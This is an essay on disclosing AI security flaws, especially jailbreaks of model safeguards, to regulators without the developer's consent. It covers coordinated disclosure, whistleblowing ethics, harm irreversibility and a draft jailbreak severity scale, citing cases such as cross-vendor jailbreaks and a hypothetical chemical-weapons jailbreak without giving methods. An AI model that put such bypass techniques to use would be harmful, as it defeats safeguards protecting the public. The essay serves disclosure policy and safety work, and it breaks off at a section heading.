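# Disclosing AI security flaws to authorities without the developer's consent

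## Who finds flaws in AI systems, and whom they can tell

A flaw in an AI system is any defect that can cause harm. It may be a vulnerability in the software around a model, a safeguard that fails, or dangerous behaviour by the model itself. The company that builds the system, called the developer, usually controls the fix, so a person who finds a flaw normally tells the developer in private and waits. Sometimes the developer disputes the finding, delays the fix or forbids the finder to tell anyone else. The finder still has evidence of a serious flaw, and a regulator, a security agency or another company might be able to act on it. Finders who tell them without the developer's consent can lose their job or be sued. If they keep quiet, users can remain exposed to a danger they don't know about.

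Such reports can have large effects. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, in June 2026 and told Anthropic; Amazon's chief executive then told US officials, who had put export controls on the model by the next evening.

### Finders and recipients

Insiders are employees, former employees or contractors who learned of a flaw through their work for the developer. They may know things that outsiders cannot find by testing, such as an internal result that the company chose not to act on. Contracted testers are people or organisations that the developer has given access under agreed terms, often deeper access than customers have. Outside researchers have no work relationship with the developer and mostly test the publicly available product.

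Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts evaluations in much the same way, as first-, second- and third-party, and notes grey areas between them. The category depends on the evaluator's access rather than its identity, so the nonprofit evaluator Transluce may do second- or third-party work. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes an exception for privileged-access work, where a non-disclosure agreement (NDA, a contract that forbids sharing specified information) may stop Transluce from following its usual practice.

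A finder can report a flaw to the developer, a coordinator, an authority or the public. The developer can repair the system. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, is a neutral body that passes the finding to every affected developer and manages the embargo, a limited period in which the public does not learn of it. A finder can also write to the other affected developers directly. An authority is a public body that can receive a report or act on one, such as a regulator, a security agency or a prosecutor. Some authorities can order actions that a coordinator can only request. The public includes the people at risk, journalists, and anyone who would like to exploit the flaw.

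A developer, a coordinator and an authority can all keep a finding confidential, but publication reaches attackers at the same time as users, and nobody can undo it. Someone who reports confidentially has to believe that the recipient can do something useful that the developer will not do, and someone who publishes also has to believe that the warning helps users more than it helps attackers. A finder can still publish after a confidential report fails, but cannot report confidentially once the finding is public.

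The distinction between private disclosure and publication is not always clear in practice. Officials can leak what they are told, and an authority that bans a product after a private tip reveals publicly that something is wrong with it. Publication can also be partial. A researcher can announce that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it, and Transluce reserves the right to give developers more detail than it gives the public.

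Legal position and risk shift with each pairing of finder and recipient, and the details vary by country and contract.

| Finder | Developer | Coordinator or other developers | Authority | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Usually part of the job; the risk is to a career | Usually a breach of contract, with doubtful protection | Strongest protection, where the law gives any | Usually a breach of contract; weakest protection |
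| Contracted tester | Usually required by the agreement | Usually needs the developer's permission | Depends on the NDA and on whether employee protections extend to testers | Allowed only on the agreed terms |
| Outside researcher | Welcome if a channel exists; the testing may still breach terms of use | Usually no duty of secrecy; same exposure over the testing | Usually free to report; same exposure over the testing | Usually no duty of secrecy; highest risk of misuse and of legal threats |

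Insiders face legal risk mostly for disclosing a flaw, while outside researchers face it mostly for how they found it. Longpre and Appel note that a developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, such terms cover much ordinary testing. New legislation has done little about this. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) found that ten US state bills on advanced AI regulate developers, but none contains a safe harbor, a rule shielding good-faith research from punishment, for security research done with AI's help.

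### What it means to lack consent

The clearest case is an explicit refusal, where the developer has read the report and asked the finder not to pass it on. The finder at least knows the developer's position and can weigh the reasons for it, which may be good. For example, a fix might be two weeks away.

When a contract forbids disclosure, the finder often signed it before anyone knew of the flaw, so the developer may never have considered whether this particular finding should stay secret. The finder can still ask for permission, and the answer will be better evidence of the developer's position than the contract is.

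A developer's silence is hard to interpret because it can follow a report that was acknowledged as well as one that was never read. *Cursor 0day*, by the AI security company Mindgard, describes an example involving Cursor, an AI coding tool. On 15 December 2025, Mindgard found that opening a malicious project in Cursor on Windows could run an attacker's program. It wrote to Cursor's security address the same day but received no confirmation. After Mindgard publicly appealed for a contact, Cursor's security chief blamed a failure in an automated process and invited the company into Cursor's private bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported flaws under the developer's rules. Mindgard resubmitted the report there, and it was closed as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme, reopened the report, reproduced the problem and confirmed that Cursor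 had the details. Mindgard's further messages went unanswered, and it published in July 2026. This is Mindgard's own account, and the company sells security testing.

By this account, Cursor never asked for secrecy. "Out of scope" means that the programme doesn't cover the report. That isn't a refusal, because it leaves open whether the finder may take the report elsewhere.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. Some 36% of the companies had no reporting channel, and only 18% addressed AI in their disclosure documents. The policies that did address AI covered threats to developers' own property more often than failures of safeguards. Among them, 90% covered model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, but just 27% covered jailbreaks,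 techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Flaws in AI models are harder to establish than typical software bugs. A typical bug either exists or does not, and anyone with the right input can show it, but everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that one junk email got through is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only require fresh training data, but a repeatable way to evade the filter is a real finding. Other failures are unacceptable even once. Claims about failures between these extremes need statistics, so Longpre and Appel recommend that a report on bad outputs include how often they appear for the relevant prompts.

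Vendors and submitters can disagree, honestly or dishonestly, about whether a report reveals a flaw. Cattell and colleagues expect that some vendors will reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify, and that some submitters will produce reports that look damning but reveal no flaw. An authority that hears only one side would need enough technical skill to tell these cases apart.

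AI flaws also carry over between models. In April 2025 CERT/CC issued a public note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists eight affected services from eight companies and reports that nearly identical prompts worked across them. If eight developers share a flaw and one asks for secrecy, the request also affects the other seven, which may not have heard of the problem. They are unlikely to hear of it from the first developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

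A software vendor can fix a flaw by correcting the code and shipping an update, but Cattell and colleagues note that a flaw in an AI model may instead require retraining, a new architecture or a narrower purpose. It can also be unclear whom to ask for a fix. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* recounts that the center once published a warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks, are vulnerable to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the products, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. CERT/CC concluded that the vendor may not be the party best suited to fix some AI problems.

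An embargo gives the developer time to fix a flaw. If no fix is likely, the embargo protects users only until someone else finds the flaw, and it has no natural end. Transluce's policy reflects this by generally sending security vulnerabilities with a specific, feasible fix to the developer first. For behavioural flaws such as deception or sycophancy, Transluce decides case by case, and one consideration is whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products without much helping attackers. Finders also have a reason not to wait too long, because developers can change a hosted model without visibly changing its version, as Cattell and colleagues observe, and the finder may then be unable to reproduce the problem.

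Finally, proof of a flaw can be dangerous. Mindgard demonstrated the Cursor flaw harmlessly, by making the tool open the Windows calculator. But to demonstrate that a model will give usable help with a biological weapon, a finder has to obtain that help or something close to it, and the evidence is then dangerous no matter who receives it. With sexual images of children, real or synthetic, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this. Their reporting tool, also named FLARE-AI, stops such a submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. For these images, an authority is the right first recipient, even if the developer would prefer otherwise.

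### Coordinated disclosure, from software to AI

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program written by a Cornell graduate student, spread across the early internet. CERT/CC opened in Pittsburgh the same month at the direction of DARPA, the US military's research agency. CERT/CC was chartered partly to serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, and it has coordinated vulnerability reports ever since.

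Coordinated disclosure developed over the following decades. The finder first tells the developer privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines it as gathering information from finders, coordinating its sharing among those concerned, and disclosing vulnerabilities and their mitigations to stakeholders "including the public". Publication is therefore part of the process from the start, and the developer gets time to prepare for it but cannot veto it. CERT/CC describes a finder as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until there is no one left to tell.

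Governments were slow to accept this. By 2017, CyberScoop reported, guidance on handling vulnerability reports had come from both the Justice Department and a Commerce Department process. Cattell and colleagues write that US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process.

The bargain between security researchers and software maintainers is under strain. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, describes it in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Researchers offered insight and confidentiality, and maintainers owed them a prompt response and credit. Valsorda argues that both the insight and the confidentiality are much less valuable now that anyone can find the same bugs with a language model. That seems right for software bugs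 in AI products, including the Cursor flaw. It is less clear for a jailbreak of a closed model, since an attacker cannot scan the safeguards like source code and has to probe them through a service that the developer can monitor. But wherever attackers can readily rediscover a flaw, a developer's request to keep it confidential for longer deserves less weight.

Coordinated disclosure was slow to reach AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning received identifiers, as software vulnerabilities do. By January 2025 CERT/CC was handling jailbreaks. Its public note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a finding that SecurityWeek attributes to the researcher Dave Kuszmar.

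The fullest proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, came in March 2025 from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and policy. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues identify three gaps in AI: no culture of reporting flaws, little infrastructure for disclosing them, and no legal protection for third-party evaluators. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find flaws now email the developer and hear nothing more, or denounce the flaw on social media, and neither ensures a fix. Longpre and Appel write that many do not report flaws at all, or tell one developer but not the others.

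The proposed remedies come from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at developers, and safe harbors for researchers who follow the rules. The proposal also calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, with the public learning of it after a delay. Recipients would include government agencies, app developers and the sites that host models. The agencies would receive reports because they need to know about flaws, but the proposal does not describe them as a place to appeal when a developer refuses to act.

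Reporting infrastructure has improved most since then. The FLARE-AI tool lets a finder fill in one form and send it to many developers, coordinators and agencies, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that it now feeds into CERT/CC's coordination system. It also allows anonymous reports, which matter most to insiders and which only three of the 12 surveyed systems accepted. But its makers describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance, and it does not prepare submissions for particular regulators such as the EU AI Office. Transluce's policy covers telling developers, hosting platforms and the public, but does not mention authorities. A finder who wants a regulator to act still has to work out which one to approach and on what legal basis.

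## How serious and how irreversible the harm must be

Reporting a flaw to authorities without the developer's consent harms the developer, and often the finder, so the flaw must be serious enough to justify that harm. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of how serious it must be. He based it on the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George asked when engineers who know of such a danger may tell the public, and when they must.

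### De George's conditions

De George offered a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. They may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. Their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

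They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
5. They have strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The first three conditions reflect a duty of loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think that employees owe their firm some loyalty, which a great enough harm can outweigh. Others say that employment is only an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty. Outside researchers never owed the developer this loyalty. The last two conditions excuse people from making large sacrifices that would probably achieve nothing.

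Taken literally, the first three conditions would let an employee with no documents go to the newspapers, provided the board had heard the complaint and dismissed it. They also leave out any harm that the disclosure itself might do. That mattered little for the Pinto, because the news that its fuel tank could rupture gave nobody a new way to hurt people, but anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it. The restatement of the conditions in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* suits AI better, because its last condition requires that the disclosure be likely to avert the danger without doing too much harm overall. Publishing an AI flaw should be permissible only if it meets that condition.

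The third condition can also be too strict. Suppose an employee learns on Monday that a model gives real help with a dangerous task, and the company plans to release the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on Friday. Complaining to each manager in turn and then to the board could easily take longer. The TU Delft version requires only the internal steps that are reasonable given the danger to others and the employee's own safety.

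### Whether a confidential report needs less

De George was writing about going public. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) separates reports made inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities and to the public through the media, and finds that the last kind raises the most ethical questions. That seems right, because a regulator, unlike newspaper readers, can protect a trade secret, ask the developer for its side and drop the matter if the finder was wrong.

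So a confidential report should need less, though how much less depends on the condition. The harm still has to be serious, because investigating a trivial flaw takes officials away from other work. But the finder doesn't have to show that the harm will happen. A modest chance that a model would help someone poison a city's water is worth an official's time. The evidence can also be weaker, because the authority can serve as De George's impartial observer. The finder needs only enough evidence to justify an investigation, and the investigators can establish the rest.

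Disclosure should still require some minimum threshold of harm, because officials can act on a mistaken report, and they can act as quickly as they did over Fable 5.

A finder who reports confidentially can still suffer for it. Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, reported its deceptions to a state regulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the company's lawyers then hounded Shultz and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. This suggests lowering the bar for permitting a confidential report further than the bar for requiring one. A credible risk of serious harm, after a real attempt to get the developer to act, seems enough to permit a report. A finder should have a duty to report only if they also have solid evidence, an authority can use it, and the likely burden on them is bearable.

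### Complicity instead of harm

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argues that De George is wrong to base a theory of whistleblowing on preventing harm, because such a theory does not match what we know about whistleblowers. They often suffer badly and prevent nothing, and sometimes no harm is left to prevent. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony came too late to save the crew, though it could help to keep a false account out of the record. Davis thinks that calling a false record a "harm" makes the word almost meaningless. Defenders of the harm-based theory reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases.

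Davis would derive the duty "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press). An employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2024) explains that, on this view, complicity is wrong regardless of its consequences. The duty therefore doesn't depend on the whistleblower's chances of success, whereas De George would excuse someone who expects to be ignored.

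Davis's and De George's accounts give different answers about AI flaws. In one case, a contracted tester finds dangerous behaviour in a model, and the developer leaves the finding out of its launch report but names the tester as evidence of careful review. Because the tester's work now helps to mislead customers, Davis's reasoning gives the tester a strong reason to speak, even if the model never hurts anyone. In another case, an employee discovers a catastrophic jailbreak the day after launch, and the developer works honestly on a fix that will take months. Nobody has done wrong, so the employee has no complicity to escape, yet an authority might urgently need to know. De George's account gives the better answer in this case. Most of the flaws in question are closer to the second case, though concealment by a developer is closer to the first.

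Davis's account also covers only current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive, since it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The account would also exclude former employees of AI companies and outside researchers.

Jing also describes the philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola's view that whistleblowing is one of the ways an organisation corrects itself. This fits a developer's internal safety testers, whose job is to report bad results. Jing objects that the view assumes an open and well-run organisation. It gives little guidance once the developer has heard the bad results and refused to act.

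### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) requires computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders do not act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". Under the code, members should first assess the situation carefully, because capricious or misguided reports can also do harm. For machine learning systems, the code requires "extraordinary care" in identifying risks, and members must report to the appropriate parties any issue that might result in major risk.

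The ACM code says members should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", not to the public. A flaw can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule, and on a narrow reading members would then have to keep it secret. But a manager who conceals a major risk has probably breached the code's duties to avoid harm and report risks, so the exception would apply.

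Under the rules of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), when someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". This duty covers fewer cases than De George's but is stricter, because it applies even if the engineer doesn't expect the warning to succeed. Another NSPE rule forbids engineers to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, with no exception for danger. However, the NSPE ethics board has read the confidentiality rules together with the engineer's primary obligation to protect the public.

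The board also holds that the duty grows with the danger. In one case, a county engineer had closed a bridge with rotten piles. The public works director, who was not an engineer, had it propped up and reopened with a five-ton limit, but log trucks and tankers kept crossing while the bridge visibly moved. The board held that the engineer should have waged a "full-bore" campaign, pressing his supervisor to enforce the limit and, if that failed, going to state and federal officials, the licensing board and prosecutors.

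In the other case, an engineer had sold a barn he designed, and the new owner cut away parts of the columns and footings that held up the roof. The engineer feared that the barn would collapse under heavy snow. He told the town supervisor, who did nothing. The NSPE board considered this danger less imminent and less widespread, and told the engineer to notify the owner, write to the supervisor, and go to county or state building officials if the town did not act within a set period.

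The barn engineer had no employer or client to obey, so his position is like an outside researcher's. He was free to approach the authorities, but the board still thought he should have told the owner first. Few AI researchers belong to NSPE, and neither code protects a member from a lawsuit. Whistleblower protection laws set their own harm thresholds.

### Harm that nobody can undo

De George's conditions concern how serious a harm is, and the NSPE cases add how soon it may come and how far it may spread. Whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards is a separate matter. A flaw that lets a chatbot insult millions of customers may cost a company a great deal, but the company can apologise, refund them and fix the model. Nobody can undo a leak of one person's medical history, even though it does less damage in total.

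Developers can often fix a flaw whose effects are permanent, so it also helps to consider the flaw and the harm separately. If attackers use a bug in a coding tool to steal passwords, an update fixes the bug but does not recover the passwords. This harm is relatively mild because the owners can change their passwords. Whether a fix is an adequate response to a report therefore depends partly on what harm remains.

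Hosted models are the easiest to repair. The developer runs every copy, so it can retrain the model, add a filter or switch the service off. It can often take a crude measure within hours while it looks for a better fix. For example, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Widening the margin blocks more attacks but also more harmless work. A developer with options like these has a fair claim to some time if it uses them, but a much weaker claim if it leaves a severe jailbreak open for months while it designs a perfect fix.

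Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A report is therefore most useful before the release, when only insiders and contracted testers are likely to know of the flaw. After the release, an embargo cannot give the developer time to fix the copies already in circulation, but a confidential report may still help an authority warn likely targets or question the developer more closely about its next release.

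Stolen weights resemble released ones, except that fewer people hold them and the holders are more likely to be hostile. A thief can remove the safeguards directly, without a jailbreak, and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. A security agency may be able to trace the copy or limit its spread in the first hours or days, but the developer may prefer to keep an embarrassing theft quiet. If a weakness would allow a theft but nothing has been stolen yet, the developer can still fix it.

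Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove dangerous information that someone has already extracted. If a hosted model gave a user working instructions for a weapon before the developer fixed the flaw, the user still has them. The developer may have logs that identify the account, but only the police or a security agency can get a warrant, so an authority has work to do even if the developer responded perfectly. The case is far less urgent if the finder holds the only copy, because the finder can secure or destroy it.

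A little arithmetic shows how irreversibility affects the decision to wait. Let p be the chance in any week that someone exploits the flaw for the first time, n the number of weeks the finder waits, and H the size of the harm. Let r be the share of the harm that people could later repair, and q the share of the risk that an immediate report would have removed. The expected cost of waiting is then roughly

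q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × (1 − r) × H.

Suppose a hypothetical flaw has a 2% chance of being exploited each week, and the finder waits twelve weeks before making a report that would have removed all the risk. The chance that someone exploits the flaw during the wait is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. If H is the harm from exploitation and people can later repair nine-tenths of it, the expected lasting harm from waiting is about 2% of H. If they can repair none of it, the expected lasting harm is 21.5% of H, ten times as much. The finder has to weigh this against the possible benefits of waiting, such as a tested fix or the discovery that the finding was mistaken.

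Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the formula shows that the usual argument for patience holds only while the harm is repairable. The argument is that waiting keeps the options open, because a finder can still report next month but cannot take back a report. If the harm is permanent, waiting can also be irreversible, because the harm may occur before the finder reports.

The value of q matters as much as r. For weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, q may be close to zero, because a report can't recover them. The prospect of irreversible harm is a reason to report quickly. Once the harm has happened, it is a reason to report only if somebody can still limit the consequences.

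Publishing a jailbreak is also more dangerous when the model's weights have been released, because it will work on the old copies for as long as anyone has them. The prospect of permanent harm is therefore a reason both to tell an authority early and to keep the method out of public view.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

De George left the word "serious" to the judgement of the person using it. Software security has a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the dispute over Fable 5 broke out. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed one on 30 June 2026, modelled on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Anthropic has since published an early draft, which covers only cybersecurity.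 It hopes the draft will let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risks in consistent terms.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
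- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

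If capability gain is zero, the graders stop scoring and classify the finding as informational. Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

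Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: when a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, when no fix is likely soon, and when the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

The same finding can become less severe over time because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects it. A finder who compares a model with last year's tools will therefore overstate the danger.

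The discoverability axis distinguishes a confidential report from publication. The score stays the same if the finder tells only a trustworthy authority, but rises to the maximum if the finder posts the method online. Because discretion keeps the score lower, a developer might treat a confidential report as less urgent than the same jailbreak posted on social media. An authority should therefore consider what the score would be if the method became public.

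The scoring system has no separate axis for irreversibility. Irreversibility is only partly covered by the option to raise the level when no fix is likely soon. Two jailbreaks could therefore get the same score even if the damage from one would last a week and the damage from the other would be permanent.

### Scoring two invented findings

Suppose a researcher discovers an unusual phrasing that gets a hosted model to point out one common kind of coding error, which its safeguards should have prevented. Two weaker models on the open market point out the same error without any trick. Suppose a second researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets another hosted model to answer almost any question about making chemical weapons, and qualified chemists judge the answers accurate and useful to experts. The CJS scale does not cover the second finding, so the scores given to that finding below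 are an analogy.

| Axis | Narrow bypass | Universal chemical-weapons jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models already give the same output | 4, because it would speed up experts and the consequences are severe |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it covers most of the steps |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High for getting the answers, lower for using them |
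| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 while confidential, full marks once public |
| Level | CJS-0 | Equivalent to CJS-4, after an upward adjustment if the total falls short |

The narrow bypass fails De George's first condition, so the finder has no good reason to override the developer's wishes. The safeguard did fail, but Anthropic, for one, deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, so getting one of them through proves little. The finder should still check that the bypass is narrow, because the score would no longer be zero if the same phrasing also worked on requests that only the strongest models can fulfil.

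The chemical-weapons jailbreak is harder to fit into the framework. Anthropic measures ease of weaponization by skill with language models, but a person with perfect instructions for a chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Those obstacles make an attack less likely but no less deadly. The zero for discoverability might also keep the total below the top band, though the graders could then raise it because a single accurate answer may be dangerous enough to demand a response. Because the harm would be so grave and permanent, the finder has a strong case for telling a competent authority quickly and almost none for publishing the method.

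0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a different scale, from 0 to 10, and gives different results. The share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects counts for 25% of the score, the share of tested models for 15%, and flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output for 30% each. If the chemical-weapons jailbreak worked on only one of five vendors, it could score at most 8, or 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3). The narrow bypass would score at least 4 if it worked on every vendor and model tested, even though its output is worthless to an attacker.

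Anthropic's measure is the better guide to whether a finder should override a developer's wishes, because it is based on what an attacker would gain. The number of affected vendors is more useful for deciding whom to tell. Anthropic's scale may have a gap when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. If it works on eight, each company could claim that the capability gain is zero because attackers can already use the other seven companies' models. A sensible grader would reject that argument and measure the gain against what attackers could do without the shared jailbreak.

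### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Developers wrote the CJS scale, and a developer will usually be the first to apply it to its own product. Developers also write their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published one. These policies commonly set thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The company that would pay for the safeguards therefore has much influence over when it needs them.

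In the developers' defence, the scale is a public draft that outsiders can criticise and apply, and graders cannot lower a provisional level. But the rule against lowering levels only prevents adjustments after the first score. Developers would be most tempted to score themselves generously on capability gain, where a zero ends the grading. Involving several companies helps somewhat, since Anthropic's partners include rivals with no interest in making Fable 5 look good. However, those rivals share an interest in a scale that is lenient on developers in general.

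Finders can gain a bounty, an audience or customers for a security firm from a dramatic jailbreak, and a finder who works for a competitor may be glad to see the product withdrawn. Honest finders also make mistakes. A security researcher with no training in chemistry may be unable to tell a working recipe from plausible nonsense. The best protection against both problems is to require evidence that would convince an impartial observer, which is De George's fourth condition, and to compare the output with what other tools already provide. Finders who cannot judge the output can say so and leave the assessment to people who can, which is far safer in a confidential report than in a blog post.

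However, no independent body issues a severity grade that both sides must accept. An intermediary can sometimes settle the facts about a software bug, as HackerOne did when it reproduced Mindgard's finding in Cursor. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a channel with unusually liberal terms that Anthropic has opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the channel does not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The finder of the chemical-weapons jailbreak would therefore have fewer places to report it, even though it is more serious than most cyber findings.

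Few private organisations could safely check such a finding, because checking it means handling the dangerous output. Governments already employ people who do this work. This is perhaps the best reason to set a lower bar for a confidential report, since the finder is asking someone qualified to judge the danger rather than demanding that everyone accept the finder's judgement. This reason is much weaker if the officials who receive the report have no technical staff or have their own quarrel with the developer.

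## Telling the developer first, and when the wait may end

Reports normally go to the developer first because it can usually check and act on a finding faster than anyone else. Its engineers can read the source code and usage logs, look for signs that someone has already exploited the flaw, and switch off the affected feature. They may know of a reason the finding is wrong, or already be testing a fix. A finder who goes straight to officials could start an investigation into a problem that an email to the developer would have settled.

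Telling the developer also strengthens a later report to an authority. Officials will want to know how the developer responded, and a finder with a written refusal is more convincing than one who only expected to be refused. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* recommends that finders make a good-faith effort to work with the vendor before publishing, even when CERT/CC has declined to handle the case.

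CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an embargo as a courtesy that the finder offers the vendor, unless a binding agreement provides otherwise. A finder can therefore notify the developer, wait a reasonable time and then approach an authority without the developer's consent.

### What adequate notice contains

The developer's staff have to be able to reproduce the flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks finders for the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, and proof such as scripts or screen recordings. It also asks for one flaw per report and for any plans to publish. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the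 Netherlands and the UK, gives software suppliers a similar list. Its ideal report has a minimal proof of concept, a write-up and an assessment of the impact.

The same prompt can produce different answers, and the developer can change a hosted model at any time. A report on a model's behaviour should therefore give the exact model and date, the settings, the full conversation, and the number of attempts and successes. If the output is dangerous, the finder can black out the worst parts and offer the full version through a secure channel.

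The report also has to reach a team that can act on it. Anthropic's policy excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" from its ordinary vulnerability process and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks, so a finder who reports a jailbreak through the security form may reach the wrong team. Even the right address may not be enough. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, write in AI Frontiers that they have needed personal contacts on the relevant teams to get their findings noticed. Most finders have no such contacts. When a product runs on another company's model, the finder may not know which company can fix the flaw, so it is safest to tell both.

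A dated record matters because it shows when the waiting period began. CISA counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor, even if nobody answers. The finder should keep the original message, any ticket number and any automated reply, which at least proves that the message arrived.

Finally, the notice should state a deadline. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, has long put one in its first message to the vendor (Project Zero, 2019). The deadline should be a plan, such as "I intend to inform the regulator on 1 March if this still works." A demand such as "pay me or I will inform the regulator" could look like extortion. Anthropic's promise not to sue covers only reports made without conditions or threats. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced vendors react badly even to a first message asking whether they pay bounties.

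### Current deadlines

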